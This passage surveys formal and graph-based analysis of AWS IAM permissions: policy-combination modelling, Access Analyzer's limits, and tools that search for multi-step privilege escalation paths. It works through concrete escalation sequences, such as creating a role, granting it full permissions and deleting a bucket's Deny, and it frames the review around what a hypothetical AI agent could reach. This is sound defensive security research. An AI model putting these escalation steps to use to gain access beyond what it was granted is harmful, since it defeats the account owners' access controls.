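The correct way to combine policies also depends on the principal and the resource. Within one account, a permissions boundary limits what a bucket's policy can grant to a role but, according to AWS, not what it grants directly to a user. Either the principal's policy or the resource's policy is normally enough to allow access within one account, but for an encryption key, the key's own policy must allow it.

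### A small language that follows the engine

The engine distinguishes case B from case C by evaluating the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. In the simplified version that Barnett and colleagues published, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Evaluate the bucket's policy for Ace and for account 111, and Ace's policy for Ace. If any of these produces an explicit Deny, refuse the request.
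2. Check that Ace's policy allows the request. If it doesn't, refuse.
3. Check that the bucket's policy allows the request for Ace or for account 111. If it allows either, allow the request.

In case B the bucket has no policy, so the third stage fails. In case C the third stage succeeds because the bucket's policy allows account 111.

To analyse such decisions, Barnett and colleagues needed a model that a solver could handle and they could compare with the engine. The engine's code is tuned for speed, and translating it directly would produce formulas that are hard for people and solvers. The public documentation is easier to read but doesn't correspond closely enough to the code. They therefore designed a small language between the two. Its programs follow the engine's control flow line by line and leave the meaning of each policy to Zelkova. Their tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, builds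 a program in this language from a set of policies and turns it into one formula.

The language has definitions, "and", "or", "not", and three basic tests:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| EvalCtx | Whether a given policy, evaluated alone for a given principal, action and resource, produces a given outcome |
| PrHasArn | Whether the principal has a given name |
| ActPrHasType | Whether the principal is of a given type, such as a user, a role or a role session |

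For case C, the program contains three definitions. Write a for the action and r for the resource:

- I: Ace's policy allows (111/Ace, a, r).
- R: the bucket's policy allows (111/Ace, a, r).
- R′: the principal is a role or a user, and the bucket's policy allows (111, a, r).

The result is I ∧ (R ∨ R′). The model represents delegation by giving Zelkova the same policy with different principals for R and R′. All three definitions share the variables a and r, so the solver has to find one action and one resource that satisfy every policy. In the example with cats and dogs, it would correctly find none.

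IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer then replaces each definition with Zelkova's formula for the policy. For the request in case C, this gives:

[111/Ace = 111/Ace ∧ a = GetObject ∧ r is in Photo] ∧ [(111/Ace = 111 ∧ a = GetObject) ∨ (111 = 111 ∧ a = GetObject)]

The names 111/Ace and 111 differ, so the first alternative in the second bracket is false. The other alternative is true whenever a is GetObject. The formula reduces to "a = GetObject ∧ r is in Photo", so Ace can read any object in the bucket.

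The principal can also be a variable, which lets a reviewer ask who can read from Photo. The formula must then include conditions on the text of the principal's name to match each role with the right account. The full model also covers role sessions, which have a longer chain of delegation because a bucket's policy may admit a session through its role or account.

### Testing the model against the engine

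The engine's code is closed, and Barnett and colleagues don't publish every detail of their translation, so for outsiders the main evidence that the model matches the engine is their conformance test. The test compared the model, the engine itself, and a third program that they wrote by hand from AWS's public documentation to find out whether the documentation describes the engine correctly.

Barnett and colleagues generated combinations of policy types and, for each policy, varied whether it allowed the request, explicitly denied it or did neither. They chose this method because most random policies and requests would have been meaningless. It produced about 1,500 test cases, and the model and the engine agreed on all of them.

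The program based on the documentation gave the wrong answer in two edge cases, and AWS changed the documentation as a result. One case involved `NotPrincipal`, an element that makes a statement apply to everyone except the principals it lists. The documentation hadn't fully described how `NotPrincipal` in a resource policy interacts with permissions boundaries. AWS now warns customers not to use `NotPrincipal` in a Deny statement for users or roles that have a permissions boundary.

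The test is good evidence about how the engine combines policies, because the number of combinations is limited and the test cases were designed to cover them. It gives little evidence about whether the model interprets each policy correctly. The generator varied whether a policy allowed a request, but didn't cover the many ways to write a policy that allows it. If Zelkova misinterpreted a wildcard or a condition on a missing key, all 1,500 cases could still pass. Barnett and colleagues accept this limitation because Zelkova has been in production for over seven years and AWS has tested it heavily. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it doesn't prove that Zelkova interprets every policy correctly.

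*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the new code matches a formal specification. The team also had to establish that the specification matched the old engine. Random tests revealed 13 differences, which the team corrected. The team then ran both engines on live traffic and found seven more mismatches that the tests had missed, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ real decisions, and AWS deployed it in 2024.

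IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer models only the combining logic and leaves the rest to Zelkova, so its task is narrower than the new engine's. Its 1,500 cases probably cover that logic much better than random tests could cover a whole policy language. They could still miss behaviour that depends on something nobody thought to vary, and Chakarov and colleagues' proof applies to the engine's code, not to this model.

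An Amazon security tool combined policies with its own handwritten logic before it switched to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer. Barnett and colleagues also ran both methods on 3,819 of the tool's requests. The answers always agreed, and the new method took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The agreement is limited evidence, because both methods rely on Zelkova. The requests also involved only identity-based policies and service control policies (SCPs), so they didn't test the kind of delegation in case C.

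Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. In a random sample of one million requests to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, the median response took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349 milliseconds. At the time of publication, Amazon's internal tools were sending it about two million requests a week. One of these is the security tool, which looks for everyone who can access sensitive customer data. Another checks that proposed changes to SCPs won't permit forbidden access or block permissions that applications need.

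When IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer finds no access, that result also depends on which policies the caller supplied. The analysis can miss access if the caller leaves out the bucket policy that grants it. Leaving out an SCP may instead make the analysis report access that AWS would refuse, which is inconvenient but safe.

### Delegation and taking on a role

AWS uses "delegation" for two arrangements. In AWS's *Examples of policies for delegating access*, the owner of a message queue lets another account send messages to it, and that account passes the access on to a group of its users. Case C works the same way. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* also uses the word for a role that principals in another account may assume, which takes two requests instead of one.

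In case C, Ace sends a single request, signed with its own credentials. The engine evaluates the bucket's policy for account 111 as part of its decision, but Ace never receives credentials for that account. The request doesn't change the principals in Held. Held also stays the same when IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer follows a longer chain from an account to a role and then to an existing session of that role, so the analysis is still a single-request check however many links the chain has.

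Now suppose that account 222 has a role named Reader, which can read from Photo, and that both accounts allow Ace to assume it. Ace can then get the object in two steps:

1. (111/Ace, sts:AssumeRole, 222/Reader, c)
2. (222/Reader, s3:GetObject, an object in Photo, c′)

The first request adds Reader to Held, and Reader's permissions replace Ace's for the second request. If Ace's administrator adds a Deny to Ace's policy that blocks reading from Photo, the request in case C fails, but Ace can still read the same object by acting as Reader.

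A model of the authorization engine can decide each of these requests, but someone has to know that the first makes the second possible. Sometimes the requests that matter are easy to identify. Barnett and colleagues describe an AWS service that assumes a role in a customer's account and sets up resources there. Before starting, the service uses IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to check that the customer's policies allow every action it needs. Its developers can list those actions in advance because they chose them, but a reviewer who wants to know what an AI agent could do has no such list.

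### What Access Analyzer reports

AWS customers can check several policies together through IAM Access Analyzer, which produces two kinds of findings about who can access a resource. Both depend on a zone of trust, the account or organisation the customer chooses to trust. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that external findings report access by principals outside this zone, and internal findings report access by users and roles inside it. AWS says it uses automated reasoning to produce the internal findings, but doesn't say whether they use IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer.

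| | External findings | Internal findings |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Anyone outside the zone of trust, except AWS's own services | Users and roles inside the zone of trust |
| Policies | Resource policies and sharing settings, with any resource control policies (RCPs) | Identity-based and resource-based policies, SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries |
| Resources | Supported resources of 15 types | Resources of 6 types that the customer selects |

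External findings don't reflect policies in other people's accounts. If the owner of Photo chooses account 222 as the zone of trust, cases A and C both produce a finding that account 111 has access. In case A, Ace's request would fail today, but account 111's administrator could change that without any action by the owner of Photo. AWS cites this possibility and the other account's privacy as reasons for reporting such access. Case B produces no finding because the bucket doesn't grant anything.

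If the zone of trust is an organisation that contains both accounts, sharing between them counts as trusted, so the external finding disappears. An internal analyzer for the same organisation can show whether Ace itself has access, because it also evaluates Ace's own policy. It should report Ace in case C but not in case A.

Internal findings cover only resources that hold data. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists two kinds of S3 buckets, two kinds of database snapshots, and the tables and streams of DynamoDB, a database service. External findings also cover encryption keys, stored secrets, Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on request) and the trust policies of roles. So an organisation can use internal findings to check who can read a bucket, but not who can use the key that encrypts its contents.

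Access Analyzer may return incomplete results, or none, for large organisations. It can't produce internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. If more than 3,000 principals can access one resource, it returns an error instead of a list, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. It can also fail for one role while producing normal findings for others. If the analysis had any of these errors, a missing finding is not evidence that a role has no access.

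The zone of trust also affects how an internal analyzer treats SCPs and RCPs. When the zone is a single account, the analyzer examines only that account's users and roles. It reports whether SCPs or RCPs exist but, according to AWS's *InternalAccessDetails*, doesn't subtract what they block from the permissions it reports. The findings may therefore overstate access by listing actions that AWS would refuse. When the zone is an organisation, Access Analyzer includes both kinds of policy in the calculation.

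The company with the AI agent needs to know whether an internal analyzer set to monitor the payroll bucket would report Clerk, which can reach the bucket only by first assuming Auditor. AWS doesn't specify this in its documentation. It describes a finding as a sign of a "possible access path" and lists understanding such paths among the benefits of internal analysis, but neither description mentions assuming a role. The one explanation AWS gives is that a principal may gain access through a combination of identity and resource policies, which would fit case C.

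The format of the findings suggests that AWS doesn't check for access that a principal could get by first assuming a role. Each finding has a field for one principal and none for an assumed role. AWS's *FindingSource* lists only policies, bucket access lists and access points (separate entrances to a bucket with their own policies) as sources of a finding's access. This evidence is indirect, since AWS could check for access through roles without showing the roles in the findings. But until AWS documents that it does, a reviewer should expect a finding for Auditor and shouldn't take the absence of one for Clerk as proof that Clerk can't get the salary files.

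The reviewer can't use Access Analyzer's findings to fill this gap. Roles aren't among the six resource types for internal findings, so an internal analyzer can't report who can assume Auditor. External findings cover role trust policies, but they report only principals outside the zone of trust, and Clerk is inside it.

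## Describing what each permitted action makes possible next

Policies list actions by name but don't describe what they do. Zelkova treats sts:AssumeRole and s3:GetObject as strings that a pattern may match. The strings don't show that AssumeRole gives the caller a second identity while GetObject only returns a file. To find the path from Clerk to Auditor, an analysis needs a description of what each action requires apart from permission (its precondition) and how it changes the state (its effect). These facts make up the relation step(s, q, s′) in the formula for Later. People have to write them down for each action, using AWS's documentation and experiments in real accounts.

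### Five requests to a classified bucket

Shevrin and Margalit show why effects matter with a role whose administrator had apparently thought about escalation and tried to prevent it. An account contains a role named dept2/Admin and a bucket named classified. The role's policy allows every action with "Role" in its name, such as creating a role or changing its policy, on any role whose name begins with "dept2/". A second statement denies the same actions on dept2/Admin itself, so the role can't raise its own permissions. The bucket's policy lets roles whose names begin with "dept1/" read its objects, and denies reading to everyone else. (AWS doesn't accept a partial wildcard in a policy's list of principals, so a real bucket policy would use a condition on the caller's name.)

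In this starting state, a single-request check returns "no" for dept2/Admin reading the bucket. The role's policy doesn't allow reading, because "GetObject" doesn't contain "Role", and the bucket's policy has a matching Deny. That Deny also makes the check return "no" for every other role outside dept1, whatever the role's own policy allows.

Whoever controls dept2/Admin can still read the bucket by making five requests. In the table, dept2/New is a role that doesn't exist at the start.

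| Request | Why AWS allows it | What it changes | Can the attacker now read the bucket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. dept2/Admin creates dept2/New | The new name begins with "dept2/" and isn't dept2/Admin | The role exists | No |
| 2. dept2/Admin gives dept2/New a policy that allows everything | As above | dept2/New may do whatever no other policy denies | No |
| 3. dept2/Admin takes on dept2/New | "AssumeRole" contains "Role", and dept2/Admin listed itself in the new role's trust policy when creating it | Held gains dept2/New | No |
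| 4. dept2/New deletes the bucket's policy | Its own policy allows this, and the bucket's Deny covers only reading | The Deny is gone | Yes |
| 5. dept2/New reads an object | Its own policy allows this, and no Deny remains | Nothing | Yes |

Shevrin and Margalit count all five requests as steps, but the read doesn't change the state. The path in the formula for Later therefore has n = 4, and Now first becomes true in s₄. Someone who repeated the single-request check after every change would get a "no" after each of the first three. By then the attacker already holds a role that can do almost anything else in the account.

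The fourth request is needed only because the bucket's Deny covers everyone outside dept1. In a simpler version from Shevrin and Margalit's slides, the Deny covers only Alice. She creates a role named Carol, which the Deny doesn't mention, so she can skip the deletion.

### Steps sorted by effect

The path to the classified bucket combines creating a principal, editing policies and taking on a role. Other paths use AWS's computing services, which run customers' programs under a role. The table below draws on Shevrin and Margalit's list of actions and on *Privilege Escalation Findings*, from the documentation for the policy scanner Cloudsplaining.

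| Kind of step | What must hold first | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taking on a role | The caller may assume the role, and its trust policy admits the caller | Held gains the role |
| Giving a role to a computing service | The caller may pass the role to the service and run a program there, and the role's trust policy admits the service | Held gains the role |
| Changing code that runs under a role | The caller may replace the code of an existing program, and someone or something then runs it | Held gains the program's role |
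| Editing a permission policy | The caller may rewrite, attach, detach or delete the policy | Effective permissions change for every principal or resource under the policy |
| Editing a trust policy | The caller may rewrite the role's trust policy | The role admits other principals |
| Creating a principal | The caller may create a user or role | A new principal exists, with a name that existing policies may match |
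| Issuing credentials for an existing user | The caller may create an access key or set a password for that user | Held gains the user |

Some of these steps give no access by themselves. Editing a trust policy leaves Held unchanged until someone assumes the role, and a new role grants nothing until it has permissions. An analysis therefore can't classify each action as dangerous or safe by examining it alone.

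A single request can also require more than one permission. AWS checks the permission iam:PassRole when a caller creates a program and asks for it to run under a particular role, not in a separate "pass role" request. The caller therefore needs permission both to create the program and to pass the role. The program also has to run. Cloudsplaining lists one combination of permissions in which the caller runs it directly and another in which a change in a database table triggers it, so removing the permission to run programs directly may not stop the caller from getting the program to run.

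Other preconditions don't involve permissions. A user can have at most two access keys, so a request to create a third fails even if every policy allows it. A managed policy, which administrators can attach to several principals, can have at most five stored versions. Shevrin and Margalit include this limit and the possibility that an attacker first deletes an old version to make room. They also include logging in to a virtual machine over the network, which needs no AWS permission. They don't model the firewalls that determine whether this login works, so they treat it as always possible.

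For Lambda functions, Shevrin and Margalit record whether the attacker has replaced the code, and they treat calling a function with replaced code as obtaining its role's credentials. The new code could instead make the attacker's remaining requests, but the result would be the same, and credentials are easier to model. Under this rule, calling a function with its original code appears to gain the attacker nothing. In the payroll example, an agent that may call the reporting program but not edit it would get no salary figures in the model, although it gets them in the real account. Miller's topology-based bound avoids this error.

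Hu and Khurshid (2023) surveyed effects much more widely for *TAC*, a system for detecting escalation. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand for any that can pass permissions from one entity to another, and grouped those they found into 219 templates. Each template consists of a source type, a receiving type and the operations that connect them. For example, adding a user to a group passes the group's permissions to the user.

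Hu and Khurshid classify 149 of the 219 templates as delegation, in which the caller uses one entity to change another's permissions. For example, a caller can update a CloudFormation stack, a set of resources that AWS builds from a written description, to give a function in the stack a different role. If Hu and Khurshid's count is about right, a list of only IAM's own actions leaves out most of the ways to pass on permissions. They say that Shevrin and Margalit's model misses delegation completely, which seems slightly harsh because the model's list of actions includes creating a CloudFormation stack.

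### Reducing the model to a manageable size

A caller who may rewrite a policy can choose from an enormous number of texts. Shevrin and Margalit reduce them to one by assuming that the attacker always writes the most permissive text. Each policy is then in one of three states: original, updated or deleted. If A(q) and D(q) mean that one of the original policy's Allow or Deny statements matches request q, the rules are:

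allows(q) = ¬deleted ∧ (updated ∨ A(q))

denies(q) = ¬deleted ∧ ¬updated ∧ D(q)

The model treats a policy the attacker updates as allowing everything and denying nothing, and a deleted policy as allowing and denying nothing. This simplification misses no paths, because anything the attacker could do with a different version of the updated policy is also possible with this one. When the attacker attaches an existing policy to a role, the model applies the policy's actual statements, because the attacker can't choose them.

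The names of new roles need similar treatment. Policies test names only against patterns, so `dept1/Alice` and `dept1/Bob` are interchangeable if no policy mentions either one specifically. The three patterns in the example are `dept1/*`, `dept2/*` and `dept2/Admin`. Matching or not matching each pattern would give eight combinations, but no name matches both of the first two, and `dept2/Admin` always matches the second. That leaves four combinations, and the model needs only one name for each. Shevrin and Margalit find the impossible combinations by comparing the patterns two at a time. They say this is enough for patterns with asterisks but not for those with question marks, where the model may let an attacker create a role with a name that can't exist.

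Each simplification can cause errors in one direction or the other.

| Modelling choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A rewritten policy allows everything | False alarms, for example if AWS's Block Public Access setting would reject the new text |
| The model has room for a fixed number of new resources | Missed paths that need more of them |
| A condition that the model doesn't cover holds in an Allow and fails in a Deny | False alarms |
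| No session policies exist | False alarms about an agent whose session starts with restrictions it can't remove |
| Reading never changes the state | Missed paths through files that contain credentials |
| Actions outside the list have no effect | Missed paths |

The model treats conditions so cautiously that its assumptions can contradict each other. In one of Shevrin and Margalit's examples, one statement allows taking on a role from certain network addresses, and another denies it from certain addresses. The model treats the request as coming from inside the allowed range and outside the denied range. If the two ranges are the same, no real request can do both, and any path that uses this step is a false alarm. Shevrin and Margalit still consider such findings worth having, because a later change to the network could make the path real.

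They justify leaving out reads differently, by assuming that the attacker already knows what the account contains. That assumption covers the names of resources, but not the passwords and access keys that people store in files. If the payroll bucket contained an administrator's access key, reading it would add the administrator to Held. A cautious model would need to record which resources may hold credentials, or treat every readable resource as if it held them.

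Incomplete lists of actions probably cause the most missed paths. Shevrin and Margalit model about 60 actions, chosen because they affect policies directly or because security researchers had already published attacks that use them. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud* describes a catalogue of 65 ways to gain permissions in AWS, 27 of which were not detected by any open-source tool that Datadog evaluated. Some closely resemble known paths. For instance, security researchers had documented the risk of passing a role to a CloudFormation stack, but not to a StackSet, which creates stacks in several places at once. Researchers are still finding new paths. According to Conference Intel's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026), the penetration tester Seth Art has confirmed 17 with the help of AI.

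Hu and Khurshid's approach should be less vulnerable to this problem, because they started from AWS's full list of operations. Their tool found the path in all 533 test cases. But a language model wrote 500 of them from AWS's documentation and published attack techniques, so the result is weak evidence about effects that nobody has documented. Hu and Khurshid also note that new AWS services may need new templates.

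Shevrin and Margalit acknowledge that their model is neither complete nor sound. They call a model "complete" if it misses nothing and "sound" if it raises no false alarms. Gacek calls the first property soundness, so the meaning of "sound" in this literature depends on the author.

### Steps that take permissions away

Shevrin and Margalit take another term, monotonicity, from research on network attacks. A model is monotonic if no action the attacker takes interferes with their ability to take another. The attacker therefore keeps every gain and never has to choose between two useful steps.

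Taking on a role only adds permissions, because the caller keeps the earlier credentials, and so does rewriting a policy to allow everything. Deny statements are the main exception. Suppose reading an encrypted bucket takes two permissions, one to fetch objects and one to decrypt them, and a role has only the first. The role may attach one existing policy to itself, and that policy allows decryption but denies fetching objects. After attaching it, the role can decrypt objects but can no longer fetch them. An analysis that only adds permissions would count both permissions and report a path that doesn't exist.

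That mistake is a false alarm, but Deny statements can also cause an analysis to miss paths. In the dept2/Admin example, the attacker reaches the classified bucket by removing a Deny. An analysis that applied every Deny at the start and then only added Allows would treat the bucket as inaccessible and miss this path.

An analyst can keep the model monotonic without missing such paths by treating the removal of a Deny as a gain. Once the attacker can delete or rewrite a policy, the analysis ignores its Deny statements but keeps its Allow statements. It also ignores any Deny that begins to apply to the attacker in later steps. This covers everything the attacker could do but produces more false alarms. For example, if the attacker's role and the bucket are in different accounts, deleting the bucket's policy removes its Deny but also the Allow that cross-account access depends on. The simplified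 analysis would keep the Allow and report access that AWS would refuse.

Shevrin and Margalit avoid this simplification by tracking which policies are in force, so their model can represent an attacker who gives up some permissions to gain more later. This greatly increases the number of states. If an account has 300 policies and each can be original, updated or deleted, there are up to 3³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴³, without counting differences in which credentials the attacker holds.

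### From easy questions to undecidable ones

If steps only add facts to a finite set, there is no need to examine combinations of states. An analysis can begin with the set K₀ of facts that hold at the start and repeatedly add whatever the steps make possible:

Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∪ {effects of every step whose preconditions are all in Kᵢ}

The calculation stops when a round adds no new facts. The final set of facts is called the closure, and an outcome is reachable in the model exactly when the closure contains it. With N possible facts, at most N rounds can add something. Hu and Khurshid's largest real configuration has 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, which makes at most 709,326 pairs of an entity and a permission it might hold. The calculation takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the configuration's size.

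*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) describes the main steps in a form that suits this method. A three-part record such as ⟨user, may assume, role⟩ represents a permission. A four-part record represents the power to create a three-part one, such as a user's power to attach an administrator's policy to a group. In one example, a user belongs to a group whose members may assume a role that can delete a data store. The first round gives the user the group's permissions, and the next adds the role's, including the deletion, without removing any records in either round.

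Even in this setting, finding the shortest path is harder than finding out whether a path exists. Kazdagli and colleagues prove that finding the shortest path in their model is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In their proof, the attacker needs access to every data store on a list, and each role opens some of them. Finding the fewest roles that together open them all is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Finding out whether the attacker can succeed at all only requires taking on every role and checking whether any data store is still closed.

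Elsewhere, Kazdagli and colleagues let each identity take on only one role per plan. The proof doesn't work under that restriction. AWS has no such rule, so an analysis that uses it could miss paths that need two roles at once.

The problem becomes harder when steps can also remove facts, and harder still when they can create new principals without limit. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies both cases. It represents a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (such as a running program), a column for each object (such as a file) and a set of rights in each cell. The system's rules are commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any series of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't have it.

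Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses commands that imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

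The proof depends on an unlimited supply of new subjects. Without commands that create anything, the table has finitely many possible contents, so an algorithm can always find the answer. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is then PSPACE-complete, and so still hard for large tables. With unlimited creation, lecture slides from Purdue University list the question as undecidable even for monotonic systems, which never remove anything, whose commands check at most two rights. Each new subject adds new facts, so the closure calculation may never finish.

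The original paper also made an error about deletions. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, and their proof that it works assumed that deletions never help cause a leak. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives a counterexample with one subject that already has the right. One command deletes the right and another restores it. The definition counts the restoration as a leak because the access-matrix cell lacked the right just before. Without the deletion, there is no leak.

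Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the result still holds. They also proposed comparing the final state with the starting state instead, so that regaining an old right wouldn't count. They showed that the general question is still undecidable under this definition. Their definition seems closer to what someone reviewing a cloud account wants to know, since a role that loses a permission and gets it back has no more access than it started with.

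None of these results settles the question for AWS. The undecidability theorem applies to the whole class of systems that Harrison and colleagues' commands can describe, whereas AWS has one particular set of actions. They make this point by comparing protection systems with programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people have proved that particular grammars aren't. They also observe that real systems limit the number of objects, which makes the question decidable but not easy. AWS limits the number of roles in an account and the length of policies, so a model that included all such limits would be finite, but it would still have far too many states to check them all.

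The question is also at least as hard as a single-request check, because Later is the same as Now when a role can take no steps. Deciding what one policy allows is already PSPACE-complete. This doesn't contradict Hu and Khurshid's polynomial-time result, because their calculation starts from a list of the permissions each entity holds, after the difficult work of interpreting wildcards and conditions is done.

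No published proof appears to settle whether the question is decidable for AWS's full set of actions if the number of new roles is unlimited. The repaired proof for single-change commands suggests one approach. In that proof, a path never needs more than a few new subjects or objects, because one new subject can stand in for many others. New AWS roles might be interchangeable in the same way if their names match the same patterns and the attacker can give them all the same policies. If someone proved this, a model would need only a fixed number of new roles to cover every path. Shevrin and Margalit choose a fixed number without such a proof, so a "no" from their model rules out only attacks that create no more resources than that.

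## Searching for what a principal can reach in several steps

A program can search for paths once someone has written down what each action requires and changes. These programs differ mainly in what they let a step change. The simplest keep every policy fixed and only let the principal take on other identities. Others also let the principal gain permissions or remove the policies that block it. Programs that model more kinds of change can find more real paths but are usually slower.

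### Graph search

Principal Mapper (PMapper), an open-source tool by Erik Steringer, draws an account as a graph. Each user or role is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first principal can become the second. Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate*, from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains the graph with five principals:

- User A may assume role B.
- Role B may start a virtual machine that runs under role D.
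- Role B may set a new password for user C or create an access key for C.
- User E has no edges in either direction.

To find everything A can become, the search starts from A and repeatedly adds the neighbours of the principals it already has:

Held₀ = {A}
Held₁ = {A, B}
Held₂ = {A, B, C, D}

The next round adds nothing, so the search stops. The search is the closure calculation with only one kind of fact, "the attacker holds this principal". It needs at most one round per principal, so it always finishes, and it can follow a chain of roles of any length.

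PMapper then combines this search with single-request checks. According to DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a query checks the principal it names and then every principal that one can pivot to. If Held* is the final set, the query asks:

∃q : principal(q) ∈ Held* ∧ allowed(s₀, q) ∧ bad(q)

For Clerk and the payroll bucket, Held* contains Auditor, so the answer is "yes".

Unit 42's tool IAM-Deescalate uses PMapper's graph to find each edge from a non-administrator to an administrator, then adds Deny statements that cut those edges. In the example, C and D are administrators, and the tool cuts three edges that start at B. Unit 42 calls B the only risky principal, but A is also risky by Unit 42's definition because it can reach the same administrators through B. Cutting B's edges stops both A and B from reaching them.

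### BloodHound's edges for AWS

The accuracy of a graph search depends on its edges. BloodHound, a path-finding tool best known for mapping Microsoft's Active Directory, gained support for AWS in July 2026. SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, says in its announcement, *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), that the commercial edition evaluates identity, resource and trust policies together with permissions boundaries, SCPs and RCPs. That edition covers more than 20 resource types and over 150 kinds of relationship. A month later, SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) introduced a free program that collects an AWS organisation's configuration and builds a graph for BloodHound, and explained how the program selects edges.

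One example is ci-deploy-role, whose own policy allows it to create Lambda functions, update their code and pass any role to a service. That policy alone could let it create a function that runs as an administrator. However, its permissions boundary allows only the Lambda actions and some logging, not iam:PassRole, so it can't pass any role, and AWSHound draws no edge for this. It can still update the code of existing functions, because both the policy and the boundary allow that, so it may still gain those functions' roles.

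AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but path searches follow only 36 of them. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* explains that whoever controls the starting node of a traversable edge must gain enough control of the end node to use that node's own outgoing edges. Being listed in a role's trust policy doesn't meet this criterion. AWSHound records the listing so that analysts can query it, but adds a traversable edge only if it finds that the principal can assume the role.

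Some attacks need roles that don't exist yet, and a fixed graph has no nodes for them. AWSHound handles the most common case with a composite edge. If a principal may create a role, attach policies to it and assume it, the principal can make itself an administrator, so AWSHound draws one edge from the principal to the whole account. Further edges lead from the account to everything in it. On the path from dept2/Admin to the classified bucket, the composite edge would replace the first three requests, provided that AWSHound checks dept2/Admin's permissions against role names not yet in use. The fourth request, which deletes the bucket's policy, doesn't appear in the graph because AWSHound treats control of the account as control of everything in it. This can cause a false alarm if an SCP protects the bucket even from administrators.

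Conditions such as network addresses and request tags have no value until someone makes a request. AWSHound treats them as unknown, keeping any Allow it can't disprove and ignoring any Deny it can't confirm. It also lists the conditions on the edge, so an analyst can see what an attacker would still have to satisfy. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* (2025) describes Neph, a tool still at an early stage, which instead uses edges called leads to mark relationships that might not work. An analyst can then test the request with a local policy simulator.

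Other choices can make AWSHound miss paths:

- It requires both the caller's policy and the trust policy to allow a role assumption, even within one account. AWS doesn't, so AWSHound's rule gives no edge from Clerk to Auditor if only Auditor's trust policy allows the request.
- It doesn't collect S3 buckets unless the user turns that on, because doing so is slow. With the default settings, the payroll bucket wouldn't be in the graph.
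- Path searches stop at stored secrets and encryption keys. Any path that continues with a stored credential is therefore missing.

The main advantage of graph search is speed. In one organisation with over 500 accounts, AWSHound produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in around 15 minutes. For an organisation that size, graph search is the obvious first analysis, and any path it finds is worth investigating. If it finds no path, that rules out only paths whose every step is already an edge in the graph.

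### What a fixed graph leaves out

Suppose Clerk can assume two roles, Editor and Runner, but Auditor's trust policy lists neither these two nor Clerk. Editor may rewrite Auditor's trust policy, but a permissions boundary prevents Editor from assuming any role. Runner may assume any role that trusts it. The agent can still become Auditor in four requests:

1. Clerk assumes Editor.
2. Clerk assumes Runner.
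3. Editor rewrites Auditor's trust policy to list Runner.
4. Runner assumes Auditor.

The starting policies don't let Editor or Runner become Auditor, so a graph drawn from them has no edge from either role to Auditor. The search stops at {Clerk, Editor, Runner} and reports that the bucket is safe. A composite edge like AWSHound's wouldn't help, because it requires one principal to hold all the necessary permissions.

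An edge also can't depend on what the attacker has obtained in earlier steps. In a demonstration organisation that SpecterOps built, the role DevOpsRunnerRole can enter the staging account only if it supplies a secret identifier, which it can read from a parameter store. The edge into the staging account shows this requirement. But AWSHound assumes attackers can meet conditions, so it would presumably draw the same edge for a role that can't read the identifier, and an analyst has to check whether the role can get it.

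### Updating the graph during the search

Hu and Khurshid's TAC avoids the problem with Editor and Runner by changing the graph as the attacker gains permissions. Its *permission flow graph* consists of entities, the permissions assigned to each, and possible flows of permissions between them. A flow is either enabled or disabled. If P(e) is the set of permissions that entity e holds, one round of propagation is:

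P′(e) = P(e) ∪ ⋃ P(d), for every entity d with an enabled flow to e

TAC repeats this until no entity gains anything. If the attacker then holds a permission that can enable a disabled flow, TAC enables that flow and starts propagating again.

Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controls a virtual machine that runs under Role 2. The machine receives Role 2's permissions, including permission to assume Role 1. Using that permission enables the flow of permissions from Role 1 to the machine. The next propagation gives the machine the target permission, which is Role 1's permission to read S3 objects.

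In the payroll account, TAC would add Editor's and Runner's permissions to Clerk's and should find the path to Auditor. If Runner didn't exist, TAC would probably still report a path, even though nobody could use the trust policy after Editor rewrote it. The published definition lets one permission enable a flow, but some real steps, such as running a new function under an existing role, need two permissions. Unless TAC's code checks for both, it will report some paths that don't work.

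TAC took at most 40 seconds on its largest real configuration, so a company could run this kind of analysis on every policy change. The analysis suits accounts where principals can edit policies or reconfigure services and Deny statements rarely affect access. The graph cannot represent a Deny or a permission that the attacker loses.

### Planning

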